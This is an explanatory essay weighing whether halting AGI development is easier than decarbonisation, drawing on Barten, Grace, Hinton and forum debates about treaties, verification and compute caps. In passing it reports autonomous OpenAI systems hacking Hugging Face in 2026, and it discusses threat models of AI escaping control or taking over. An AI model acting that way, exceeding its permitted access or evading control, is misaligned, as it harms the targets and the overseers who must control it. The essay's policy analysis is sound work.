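# Decarbonisation and a halt to AI development: the dispute over which is easier

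## The two problems and what "easier" can mean

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue that governments could halt its development more easily than they could stop climate change. They reason that stopping climate change means rebuilding the world's energy and transport systems, whereas only a small number of specialists are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and governments could tell them to stop. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Critics answer that a halt would be harder for countries to agree on, define, verify and maintain, or that the two problems are too different for the comparison to guide policy.

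### Why emissions have to reach net zero

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which traps heat. Over the past six decades, land and oceans have absorbed about 56% of the CO2 people emit each year, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The rest stays in the air, much of it for centuries, so each year's emissions add to a stock that has been growing since the Industrial Revolution. In its *Summary for Policymakers*, the IPCC put net CO2 emissions from 1850 to 2019 at 2,400 billion tonnes, give or take 240 billion, about 42% of it after 1989.

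Warming rises almost in proportion to cumulative CO2 emissions. The IPCC's best estimate, which the South African consultancy Eighty20 restates in *Carbon Overload*, is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The 2,400 billion tonnes emitted up to 2019 therefore account for about 1.1°C. Methane and other gases add to this warming, while airborne particles from pollution mask part of it.

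The formula also shows why cutting emissions only slows the warming. In *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the Global Carbon Project, an international research group that tracks CO2 each year, projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. Emissions at that rate add about 0.02°C of warming a year. If countries halved them, the temperature would still rise by about 0.01°C a year.

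Halving emissions would steady the amount of CO2 in the air for a while, because land and oceans absorb roughly half of what people emit. But it would not stop warming. The oceans warm slowly, so temperatures would keep rising in response to the CO2 already in the air, and natural uptake would weaken once the concentration stopped rising. When emissions reach net zero, meaning that removals from the air balance whatever people still emit, the concentration falls slowly as the oceans go on absorbing CO2, and this roughly cancels the delayed warming. The IPCC therefore found in 2021, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021), that holding warming at any particular level requires at least net-zero CO2, along with strong cuts in other greenhouse gases. For 1.5°C, the more ambitious goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement, the Global Carbon Project puts the remaining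 CO2 allowance at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

In principle, countries could reach net zero by removing CO2 instead of avoiding emissions, but the newer removal methods, which exclude tree planting, remove only about 2 million tonnes a year, equal to less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. New forests remove far more, though only about half of what permanent deforestation emits. *Net Zero* (Allen et al., 2022) adds that a durable balance has to match like with like, so carbon from geological sources should not be offset by carbon stored in living things. For the foreseeable future, then, net zero mostly means decarbonisation, which is replacing equipment and processes that emit CO2 with ones that do not.

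That equipment is used throughout the economy. Coal feeds power stations and steelworks; oil moves cars, lorries, ships and aircraft; gas heats buildings and generates electricity. Cement works emit CO2 both from their fuel and from the limestone they heat. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a projection of 38.2 billion tonnes from these sources in 2026, counting cement under "fossil" emissions as the Global Carbon Project does. That is 0.4% less than in 2025, but the range runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Land-use change, chiefly the clearing, burning and degradation of forests and peatland, accounts for the other 5.1 billion tonnes, which is harder to estimate.

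### How developers make a frontier model

The most capable AI systems of the day, or frontier models, are neural networks, which are mathematical structures made up of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers design the network and choose how to score it, for example by how well it predicts the next word in a text. They run the network on an enormous body of data, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. Thousands of specialised chips work in parallel on this for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further, for example on human ratings of its answers or on problems with checkable solutions, and connect it to software tools.

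Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process. For the main run, engineers estimate it at about six operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Capability rises fairly regularly with training compute, which is why companies keep buying more chips and why many proposals for a halt would cap training compute. Capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Researchers raise this efficiency by finding better methods.

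Developers set the score and the training data rather than writing the system's behaviour as instructions, and they mostly cannot read the weights that result. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) bases his case for a ban on this. He argues that if developers cannot read a system's workings, they cannot reliably predict what it will do in pursuit of a goal. Companies are also working to make systems more autonomous, so that people supervise fewer steps. Once such systems match human experts at AI research, they could help build their successors faster than people could follow. The eventual result would be superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people across nearly all fields, and Aguirre thinks people could not control one. At worst, he expects human extinction. Writers on the subject use the term existential risk for a risk of extinction or of the permanent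 loss of humanity's prospects. Aguirre also thinks some dangers, such as war between rival states and extreme concentration of power, would remain even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people want.

Others doubt parts of this chain. Gila, a software engineer, accepts that autonomous systems will have aims their makers did not choose and that companies and armies will use them heavily, but considers the risk real but not existential. Other doubters dispute that systems will have such aims. They say language models already follow most of the nuances of ordinary moral instructions, and they see no strong reason why a system's motives should go wrong in new situations while its skills carry over intact. The disagreement is about systems more capable than any researchers have observed, so existing models provide only indirect evidence.

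Some people who take the danger seriously still do not want to stop AI development. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He judges the timing by the interests of existing people, who will die of ageing and disease if nothing changes, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who agrees with him could think a long halt would be easy and still oppose it.

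### What a halt would stop

A halt here means an enforced stop to building more capable general AI systems. Proposed halts vary widely in duration.

The mildest halt is a short pause tied to a date or a stage of development. Similarly, biologists in 1974 suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and soon resumed them under safety guidelines. Bostrom also favours a brief pause, but a late one. Under many of his assumptions, developers should move quickly to AGI and then wait a short while before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A short pause can also turn into a long one. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, after the Fukushima accident, became part of a complete exit from nuclear power.

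A conditional stop lasts until some test is met. In *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a former engineer proposed delaying AGI until alignment research had made it safe enough, which he said might be soon or never. Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, would also wait for governance and verification (the means of checking that others are keeping to the rules) to catch up. Somebody has to decide when the test is met. One reader of the LessWrong post doubted that officials could say what chance of irreparable harm is too high, or estimate the chance for a given system. The engineer replied that a public body of experts with no ties to AI research could do it, much as the Dutch environmental planning agency advises politicians on climate, and that any risk above some threshold, say 1%, might count as too high. If no method exists for showing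 that a system falls below the threshold, a conditional stop goes on indefinitely.

Advocates of a lasting ban accept that from the outset. Aguirre would bar systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He would steer investment into "tool AI", which may be very strong in one or two of these respects but not all three. Even he allows that humanity might later choose to build the barred systems, once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely. His ban differs from a conditional stop mainly in that building stays forbidden unless humanity as a whole decides otherwise.

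Net zero is more comparable to a lasting ban on AI development than to a six-month pause. Countries would have to maintain net zero indefinitely, because warming resumes as soon as net emissions do. A six-month pause will naturally look easier because it is temporary.

A halt to development, as most of its advocates describe it, would also not require switching off AI that people already use. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and a company can keep running it for customers after it stops training a successor. Decarbonisation, however, has to cover existing machines as well as new ones. If governments banned only new coal plants and petrol cars, the existing ones would still produce their committed emissions, the CO2 that plants, vehicles and buildings will release if their owners use them for a normal lifetime.

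The line between developing a model and using it is not always clear. Developers can make an existing model more capable by training it a little further, connecting it to better tools or letting it use more computation on each answer, and the rules of a halt would have to specify which of these count as development. Aguirre would put hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI systems, which would also restrict some uses of existing models.

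### Four senses of "easier"

One task may be easier than another because people know better what to do. For climate change, the target is precise and many of the means of reaching it are already on sale. Carbon Brief reports that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. The forum version of Sharpe's essay says the solution for AI, not building it, is "obvious (though not easy)". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is clearer what to do about climate change. A commenter on *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* argued that it is unclear how to stop work on AGI without stopping AI research in general, because nobody knows which line of research will lead to AGI.

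Even when the remedy is known, carrying it out is a burden. Decarbonisation requires spending on physical equipment, while a halt would mainly mean forgoing benefits such as profits, medicines or military strength. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that the first remedies people saw, a drastic cut in energy use and a stop to advanced models, were both highly burdensome, but that invention can lighten such burdens. Better solar panels are an example for climate, and better alignment techniques might play the same role for AI.

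A low bill does not guarantee agreement. Suppose that two fleets share a fishing ground and that both would do better in the long run by catching less. Catching less takes no new equipment, and it even saves fuel. The pseudonymous blogger act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, ranks the outcomes for each fleet from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| | Other fleet holds back | Other fleet overfishes |
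|---|---|---|
| Your fleet holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Your fleet overfishes | 4 | 2 |

Your fleet does better by overfishing whatever the other fleet does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other overfishes. The other fleet faces the same choice, so both overfish and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The obstacle is that neither fleet can count on the other to hold back, and making restraint easier to carry out would not remove that obstacle unless the temptation to overfish also shrank.

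An agreement must also be enforced, because a government can sign it and cheat, or sign in good faith and fail to control its own companies. Inspectors can detect violations more easily when the forbidden activity is large and conspicuous. Aguirre thinks AI development meets this condition, since a handful of companies make the specialised chips. act65 counters that it lacks the signs of a nuclear test, such as seismic waves, and that methods for checking it remain largely speculative. The original argument does not address enforcement. Even if it would be simple to order a small number of specialists to stop, they might not obey, and a rival government might not be able to tell whether they had.

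## The case that halting AI is the easier task

The argument that a halt would be easier compares how many people each task would disturb. In numbered steps, it runs as follows:

1. Decarbonisation means replacing equipment that nearly everyone uses.
2. AGI does not exist yet, so a halt would leave people with nothing to replace.
3. Only a small number of people can build AGI.
4. Far fewer people would therefore have to change what they do under a halt than under decarbonisation.
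5. A task is easier when fewer people have to change what they do.

If all of this is right, halting AI is the easier task. The conclusion depends on the last step, which advocates seldom state. A small group can be hard to move if its members are powerful and have a lot to lose.

The argument depends more on the fact that AGI does not exist yet than on how few developers are trying to build it. Governments could in principle end most CO2 emissions by ordering the companies that extract coal, oil and gas to stop, and these companies are far fewer than the people who burn the fuels. Governments do not give that order because homes would go cold and lorries would stop. A halt to AI development would leave existing AI in use, so people would lose only future benefits, which they do not yet depend on.

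Barten (2024), in the TIME article *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late*, wrote that AGI had "yet to be achieved". Since definitions of AGI differ, people may disagree about when that stops being true. The argument can still hold despite some disagreement, because it requires only that few people depend on the systems a halt would forbid, and few would depend on a system that first met someone's definition of AGI last week.

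The numbered version is a reconstruction, as the argument's advocates tend to assert only one or two of the steps. Even Otto Barten, who worked on energy before he turned to AI, does not contrast the world's infrastructure with a small group of specialists, either in his LessWrong posts on stopping AGI or in a long interview he gave in 2024.

### Otto Barten's route from climate to AI

Barten, the former engineer who wrote *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, has a degree in theoretical physics and a master's in sustainable energy technology, according to the London Futurists podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*. He worked as a sustainable energy engineer and data scientist. In 2021 he co-founded the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate. In an interview with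 Fleming (2024), *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late?*, Barten said that a lecture by the futurist Anders Sandberg had changed his course about five years earlier. It left him shocked that humanity might be on the way to causing its own extinction and was making no organised attempt to avoid it.

He was still active in two climate organisations when he wrote the LessWrong post *Looking for non-AI people to work on AGI risks*. Many of his colleagues there feared that climate change would drive humanity extinct. He shared the worry but thought AGI was much more likely to cause extinction. He also thought people could still stop its development, and that stopping it made more sense than fleeing to Mars or connecting human brains to machines, though he added that this was "not going to be an easy goal to achieve". He preferred a halt because he thought the danger was so large and the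 alternatives so poor, which is not the same as claiming that a halt is easier than decarbonisation.

One reader who replied to him was moving in the opposite direction, from AI to climate change, and thought AGI would be "relatively easy to stop, at least inside a country", though stopping it in several countries would be trickier. The reader argued that AGI would probably require experiments with novel hardware, which are more visible than people writing code. Frontier developers have since relied on very large numbers of commercially made chips. Their work takes up a lot of physical space, as the reader expected, but the equipment is less unusual than the reader predicted.

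In comments listed with his post *Tune AGI intelligence by easy goals*, Barten wrote that he could not imagine anyone solving climate change without state intervention, and he thought the same of AI. He thought that because AI companies and academics both strongly opposed delaying AGI, a delay would require a force at least as powerful as the two combined. The only one he could think of was a popular movement, because companies could outspend anyone who relied on lobbying or think tanks.

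Barten's view complicates the argument that a halt would be easy because few people build AI. Even if only a few people have to stop, it may take millions of others who care enough to demand it. In that respect a halt looks more like climate policy than the numbered argument suggests. In 2024 Barten told Fleming that, according to his organisation's research, only 15% of the American public knew that AI might cause human extinction, up from 7% a few years earlier. He thought a treaty would be hard to get while the figure stayed so low, and that it might be "too early" for one. He expected AI progress to raise the figure, but did not know whether it would rise in time.

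### The exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo

Barten wrote his 2020 post *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* after a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who has since become known for his forecasts of AI progress. Kokotajlo opposed postponement for three main reasons, which Barten set out and answered in the post.

Kokotajlo expected calls for postponement to turn AI researchers against the people working on safety, who would need the researchers' help. Barten replied that a separate group could call for postponement. He also thought the threat of regulation would push companies to spend more on alignment, since they would need it to get permission to build. Kokotajlo said that evidence for this effect, such as research on how people in the field would react, could change his mind.

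He also thought any useful regulation would be difficult to pass. Barten agreed, but said the attempt was worth exploring because the benefit would be very large and nobody knew how difficult it would be. This is a reason to try for a halt, but it includes no estimate of how hard one would be.

Kokotajlo's remaining worry was that if governments restricted AGI research while chips and other kinds of AI kept improving, researchers who later resumed work could advance very quickly with the better equipment. He thought a sudden advance would probably be more dangerous than a gradual one. Barten conceded that this required more thought. He later argued that it would matter only if governments had to lift the restriction before AGI was safe, and if progress would otherwise have been slow.

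One reader also objected that the effort would do more good in safety research. Barten answered that most people cannot contribute to such research but could argue for postponement. Another reader argued that if one company holds back, its rival gains an edge; if a country restrains both companies, another country gains the edge; and if every country signs a treaty, a criminal or terrorist group gains it. The reader added that the reward for breaking the treaty grows as more parties keep to it.

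Barten replied that he doubted criminals could easily build something that legal and heavily funded laboratories were finding so hard. He also thought that countries with no prospect of building AGI would lose nothing by signing a treaty and would be safer for it, so a global treaty would amount to roughly the same thing as a deal between the United States and China. This applies the small-numbers premise to states. But he noted that the countries trying to build AGI, whose agreement matters most, would be the least inclined to sign.

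His other reply concerned free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. He pointed out that the reader's objection applies equally to taxes, defence against a common enemy and climate action that does not pay for itself. All of these exist anyway, because countries at some point realise that avoiding a loss for everyone is worth more than coming out ahead of their rivals. They often formalise this in treaties, which he said had "varying but nonzero success".

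The reply answers the claim that free-riding makes agreement impossible, but it does not show that halting AI is easier than stopping climate change, since it uses climate action as the example of what countries can manage. It also does not establish how much success is enough. A climate treaty that only some countries keep still prevents some warming. For AI, Barten himself set a stricter standard in 2024, when he told Fleming that efforts to stop its spread would have to do better than those against nuclear weapons because "we cannot fail once".

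By then Barten had proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which the leading AI nations would agree in advance to pause training runs above a certain size within their borders if AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when that had happened. Because nothing stops until then, the initial sacrifice is small and people would keep the benefits of AI for longer. The plan relies on few countries being able to train models that large. As with other conditional stops, the difficulty is judging when the condition is met. Barten said that it was unlikely anyone would know exactly where the danger point lay, so the limit would need a large safety margin. He also thought AI chips might be harder to track than nuclear equipment.

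### A sacrifice for a few companies

A participant in a 2022 LessWrong discussion argued that if researchers were going to fail at alignment, the way out was to make sure nobody built AGI, and that this was more realistic than it sounded. The participant said governments' record on covid and climate change should not be too discouraging, because policies on both were very unpopular for requiring sacrifices from the whole population, whereas a policy against AGI would require them only from a small number of companies.

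A task that disturbs fewer people may be easier because voters are less likely to punish a government for it. The participant also argued that AI researchers would obey a ban, since many are wealthy and respected and have a lot to lose by breaking the law, and that a ban would at least stop them from publishing their results.

This argument depended on AGI being expensive to develop. If it is, only large companies that expect large profits will attempt it, and they will stop investing once a law removes the prospect of profit. Another participant, who broadly agreed, estimated that regulators might have fewer than 20 Western firms to watch if an AGI project cost more than $1 billion. But if the computing cost less than about $100 million, and as many organisations could build AGI as can run a hedge fund, policy would probably not help much. This participant also thought that regulators would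 never reach secret government supercomputers, so governments would have to restrain themselves.

The premise that few people can build AGI depends partly on the cost of training a model, and that cost can change. Decarbonisation involves everyone who uses cars and heating, and their number does not depend on that cost.

Others in the discussion doubted that having few targets makes regulation easy. One pointed out that special interests care intensely about the rules that affect them while the public cares only a little, which usually favours the special interests. On this view, concentrating the sacrifice on a few rich companies creates determined opponents. Carbon taxes spread the cost more widely and anger more voters, but each voter has less reason to lobby against them. Which kind of resistance is harder to overcome depends on how much the public cares, so Barten's worry about awareness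 applies here too.

The sceptics also offered a test case in gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Few laboratories do this work and very few people would miss it, so by the argument from small numbers it should be easy to halt. The United States stopped federal funding for some of it but dropped the moratorium after three years. The moratorium did not forbid the research, and one participant complained that a leading scientist kept his funding after officials decided that his work fell outside the definition. Governments never attempted a full ban on this research, so the case does not show that a ban on AGI would fail, but it does show that small numbers alone were not enough to bring about a ban.

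The participant who first drew the contrast with climate and covid thought an agreement with China was impossible at the time, because prominent people did not believe in the threat. An argument that most public intellectuals agreed on might change that. So the participant's claim that halting AI is easier, like the one made by the reader who was leaving AI for climate work, was strongest for policy within one country.

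### Katja Grace on restraint and coordination

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has argued that people give up on slowing AI too quickly. Her examples of slowing down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) include cutting general funding for AI, moving researchers from risky projects to safer ones, and halting some categories of work until people can be confident they are safe. Only the last of these is a halt, so much of her evidence concerns an easier task than the one in the numbered argument.

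The researcher Steven Byrnes had objected under Barten's 2020 post that regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. Grace answered that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution or for ethical reasons. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Concern about safety or ethics has also slowed nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries have hardly pursued the genetic modification of people, although they have no explicit agreement to avoid it and she thinks it could make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

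Several of these cases fit the premise that it is easier to give up something that does not exist yet. Nobody had to give up an established practice of human cloning or a working geoengineering system. The parallels are weaker where the incentives differ. Countries that decided against human cloning did not fear that a rival would soon use it to overpower them militarily, but many governments and companies fear something like that about AI. Grace's list includes nuclear and biological weapons, which would be better parallels, but she allowed that these weapons might not be very useful.

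Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories that the danger was enormous would be enough for "a decent slow-down", though she said she did not have much evidence for this. She also quoted a contrary view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk. He thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Both think the leaders matter, but they disagree about how soon others would replace them. Grace thought that huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, though she was not sure and suspected that regulation often slows things for longer. She considered even a short delay valuable because it would give researchers and governments more time to prepare.

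Part of Grace's case does not depend on small numbers. She pointed out that coordination need not take the form of a treaty that every party is tempted to break, though people often imagine it that way. Almost everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty, because they know it is bad for them. If AI is likely to kill its own builders, then a well-informed builder has no reason to want it, and spreading good information could achieve much of what an agreement would. This would be an advantage over climate change, where a person who burns petrol gets the whole benefit and bears only a tiny share of the harm. The advantage shrinks as builders become more confident that they will survive and win. Grace said that few people are pessimistic enough about AI for the comparison with sand to hold exactly.

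Grace also argued that it takes less skill to obstruct something than to build it. Critics of regulation worry that officials do not understand AI. She replied that badly informed rules slow industries down every day, usually by accident, because there are many more ways to make something work badly than to make it work well. Decarbonisation does differ in this respect, because engineers have to build an electricity system that keeps running. But clumsy rules are better suited to slowing AI than to halting it, because researchers and money can move to any route to AGI that the rules leave open.

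Grace returned to the subject in April 2026 in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace 2026). Her earlier guess was about ten leaders, but here she named only four: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All four say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, yet they continue to build it, apparently because they feel trapped in an arms race. She asked what prevents people so rich, powerful and clever from agreeing to stop together. She thought they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to verify and enforce a pause. China's leader would also have to agree, and she asked whether anyone had found him unwilling to talk or impossible to sway with incentives.

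Her essay states most directly the premise that only a few people need to agree to a halt. It consists mostly of questions, and readers offered answers. One said that most of these executives depend on investors and boards who support them because they are making progress in AI, so an executive who stopped might lose the power to stop anyone else. Another reader said that chief executives do not control their companies as fully as they like others to think. If so, more than five people have to agree, including investors who have never said that AI might kill everyone. Another reply was that each company may prefer a good chance of winning the race outright to a guaranteed share of a peaceful outcome.

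Grace's question challenges the executives' account of their situation. If they believe what they say about the danger, they have an unusually strong reason to seek an agreement. That could make a halt easier than is commonly thought, but Grace does not compare it with tackling climate change, and her questions do not settle which is easier.

### Easier than aligning AI

Some advocates of a halt compare it with other ways of avoiding an AI disaster rather than with decarbonisation. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good they can, argues that a pause need only be easier than those alternatives. Someone choosing between a cannon and their hand to hurl a rock does not have to calculate the force of each. The main alternative to a pause is to solve alignment before anyone builds AGI, so the relevant question is which of the two is less likely to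 fail.

Grace had made a similar complaint in 2022, that people worried about AI had spent years trying to design a safe superhuman machine but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She thought it far from obvious that slowing AI down was the harder task.

This comparison neither supports nor depends on the numbered steps. A person could accept that halting AI is much harder than decarbonisation and still favour a halt, so long as they think aligning AI is harder still. Whether a halt is easier or harder than decarbonisation would affect only how hopeful they should be.

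The comparison is difficult because nobody knows how hard alignment is. The essay reports the view of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose estimate ranges from trivial to impossible, with the most weight between inventing the steam engine and landing on the moon with Apollo. Olah also thinks that a world in which alignment is easy and one in which it is impossible could look much the same at this stage. The essay treats this uncertainty as a reason for caution. The uncertainty also makes the cannon and the hand a poor analogy, because it is obvious which of those throws harder.

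The essay supports the premise that a halt would take little away from people, since it would stop only general-purpose systems that pursue goals on their own and would leave most of the AI industry in business. It also points to Germany's nuclear exit, which closed plants that had supplied about a fifth of the country's power. Public opposition to nuclear energy rose from 31% to 73% within a year of the Fukushima accident, and estimates of the cost of the exit start at €18 billion. If voters will accept that for the sake of safety, they might accept the loss of a technology they have never used. But Germany had other ways to generate electricity, and it could close its reactors without asking anyone else to do the same. A country that gives up AGI on its own may only ensure that someone else builds it first.

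## The case that halting AI is harder, or that the comparison misleads

### Hinton's comparison with climate change

Geoffrey Hinton dismissed a pause in AI development in 2023, and one reason he gave was the fear that a rival would build AGI anyway. He had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and more than 1,100 technology figures had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most advanced systems. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reports that Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and told CNN that China would not stop if the United States did. Hinton agreed that the risk was existential, but he thought AI had so many possible benefits that companies should keep developing it and put comparable resources into making it safe.

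In May 2023, Hinton told Reuters that AI might turn out to be more urgent than climate change. Das (2023), in *AI is a more urgent risk than climate change*, quotes him as saying of climate change, "You just stop burning carbon", and "eventually things will be OK". Hinton said it was not so clear what people should do about AI.

"Stop burning carbon" states a goal without saying how to reach it. The equivalent instruction for AI is to stop building it. Hinton's contrast between a known remedy for climate change and an unknown one for AI therefore holds only if a halt is already ruled out. He had ruled out a halt as unrealistic, but he did not ask whether it was realistic to stop burning carbon. Three years later, people still emit about 38 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 a year. For both problems, it is clear what would work but unclear what governments will actually do.

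The remark makes more sense as a claim about substitutes. People want electricity and transport, and engineers know how to supply most of both without CO2. People want advanced AI for its capability, which also makes it dangerous, and nobody has shown how to supply the capability of a superintelligence without the danger. Steve Newman, who wrote the climate essay in Second Thoughts, points out that clean technologies are now often cheaper than polluting ones, so even companies that don't care about the climate have a reason to adopt them. He thinks safe AI is unlikely ever to be more profitable than unsafe AI. On this reading, a halt may be harder to sustain than decarbonisation because governments would have no substitute to offer people who want the AI it forbids.

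*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate worker, makes a similar point. Restraint is harder to argue for with AI than it ever was in climate policy, because AI companies are pursuing benefits on the scale of curing cancer, and nobody ever claimed such benefits for fossil fuels. But people already depend on fossil fuels and do not yet depend on AGI, so which they defend more fiercely may come down to how far they believe the companies' promises.

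Some people who work on AI safety no longer think the remedy is so obscure. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* argues that both problems lack political will more than technical fixes. It quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who used to think that preventing AI systems from acting on the wrong goals would take deep new insights. He now thinks developers could probably remove much of the problem by doing about 40 things, none of which seems very hard. According to Dahlgren, he still puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40%, so he evidently does not count on developers to do them. If he is right about the list, AI is more like climate change than Hinton thought in 2023. But the case for a halt would be weaker, because getting companies to work through the list might be easier than getting them to stop.

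### What Hinton has said since

Hinton has continued to warn of extinction. Fortune (2025) gives his estimate as a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity after superintelligence arrives. In April 2026, according to Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026), he complained that opponents of regulation present it as a brake, when they want a very fast car that nobody can steer. He guessed that about 1% of work on AI went into making it safer. That June, in Fortune (2026), he blamed money, saying that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would just build a huge computer and get on with it.

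By September he wanted to do more than steer AI development. WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) describes him as joining the call to slow it, a week after he addressed a briefing for American senators. He has also told *The Times* that governments should ban the development of superintelligence, according to Kommersant's *«Крестный отец» ИИ считает его способным уничтожить человечество*. He argued that people would be fools to build it while scientists do not agree that it can be built safely and kept under control.

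Yet in an October interview Hinton insisted that AI as a whole would not stop, because it is too valuable to science and medicine and has too much money behind it. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he now wants companies to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must do for the US Food and Drug Administration. He thought there might be only a year or two left to set this up. In a later *Guardian* interview, he compared the current approach to the one taken with thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports his complaint that technology companies want to release first and face lawsuits afterwards. He also asked for binding rules and international cooperation, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından korkutan uyarı* (2026).

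These positions are consistent if the ban covers only superintelligence and other AI development continues under an approval system. Such a ban is narrower than a halt on all more capable general systems, but it would still need a definition, an enforcer and China's agreement, as would the pause proposed in 2023. Hinton has therefore come to support something close to what he once dismissed, so his 2023 remark is poor evidence that nobody knows what to do about AI. His support does not show that a halt would be easy, since he can think a ban is right and still doubt that governments will pass one.

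Hinton's rule requiring approval before release would not halt AI development either, because a company could still build a dangerous system and run it on its own premises. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI systems hacked the company Hugging Face, which some commentators played down as a test with the guardrails deliberately off. The rule would not have applied to such a test, because tests take place before release.

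### The practical objections of 2020

Many readers who responded to Otto Barten's 2020 call to postpone AGI thought a halt would fail. Steven Byrnes, who had said that everyone likes research, expected researchers who thought a treaty was stupid to move to a country that had not signed it. He added that a secret military laboratory might build AGI. He also thought advocates would have to win over the scientific community before they could hope to pass a law, and wondered whether they would still need one after that.

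Climate policy has a version of the first problem, since a steelworks can move to a country without a carbon price. But the steelworks then adds only its own emissions to the total, whereas researchers who move defeat the purpose of the halt everywhere if they succeed in building AGI. It may not matter much which researchers leave. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton estimates that AI would have arrived only a week or two later without him. Advocates of a halt can answer that researchers cannot take a data centre with them. The objection then depends on how well governments can track the chips.

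A reader who had followed the debate since the 1990s gave the fullest account of the politics. A campaigner has to get one part of a government to notice the issue, compete there with everyone else who has an opinion, accept compromises, and then persuade all the other parts to agree. People spend whole careers getting weakened versions of what they wanted. Nearly every government would then have to adopt compatible rules and apply them to its own laboratories, while suspecting the others of cheating. In the reader's view, leaders would easily believe that their own experts were too clever to cause a disaster and that the other side's were not.

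Most of this is also true of climate treaties, so it shows that a halt is hard but not that it is harder than decarbonisation. An article on AI governance in Just Security, a website on law and security policy, names the world's poor handling of collective problems as one of three obstacles, with the climate crisis as the chief example. The other two are that states hesitate to regulate AI because they fear driving innovation elsewhere, and that private companies now control much of the research as well as the products.

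The reader's other worry, which has no close parallel in climate policy, is that a ban that only partly worked might drive AI research into secrecy, where fewer outsiders could warn that a plan was about to go badly wrong. The most careful developers would obey, leaving the field to the least careful. Developers who suspected their rivals of cheating would hurry to catch up, and those who believed their rivals were obeying would see a chance to get ahead and dominate them.

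Barten had argued that trying would do little harm, because the worst outcome was a shorter delay than he hoped for. If the reader was right, AGI could instead arrive almost as soon as before and be built by more reckless developers. With climate policy, partial compliance still prevents some warming. This difference is a better argument than the general complaint about politics for thinking that a halt is harder, but it depends on a prediction about how developers would behave, and no government has yet imposed a halt that would test it.

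One reader thought the most workable plan would be to treat AGI like an illegal biological weapons programme, but saw three differences from AI. Biologists who cannot make weapons can still study bacteria and viruses, biological weapons have never been central to any country's arsenal, and they have no beneficial use. This reader feared global policing that was both repressive and ineffective. Another reader pointed out that governments have resorted to assassination, bombing and war to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and expected them to do the same if they came to see AI research as an existential threat.

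Another suggestion, from a reader, was to regulate how people build AI rather than ban it. The reader compared AI to drugs and prostitution, saying that governments find it easier to control how and where these happen than to abolish them, and proposed strict guidelines and monitoring like those for nuclear or medical research. Hinton's approval scheme is of this type. It would probably not go far enough for Barten. As an engineer, he had seen that people build things by trial and error, and he thought that doing this with AGI was sure to end badly.

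At least one of the objections has weakened since 2020, when a reader called worry about AGI a fringe belief and saw nothing like the political consensus that a halt would need. In September 2026, United States senators held a briefing on the subject. According to Huxiu, Hinton left slightly more hopeful, but he cautioned that the senators who chose to attend were already concerned and did not represent Congress as a whole.

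### An event or an accumulation

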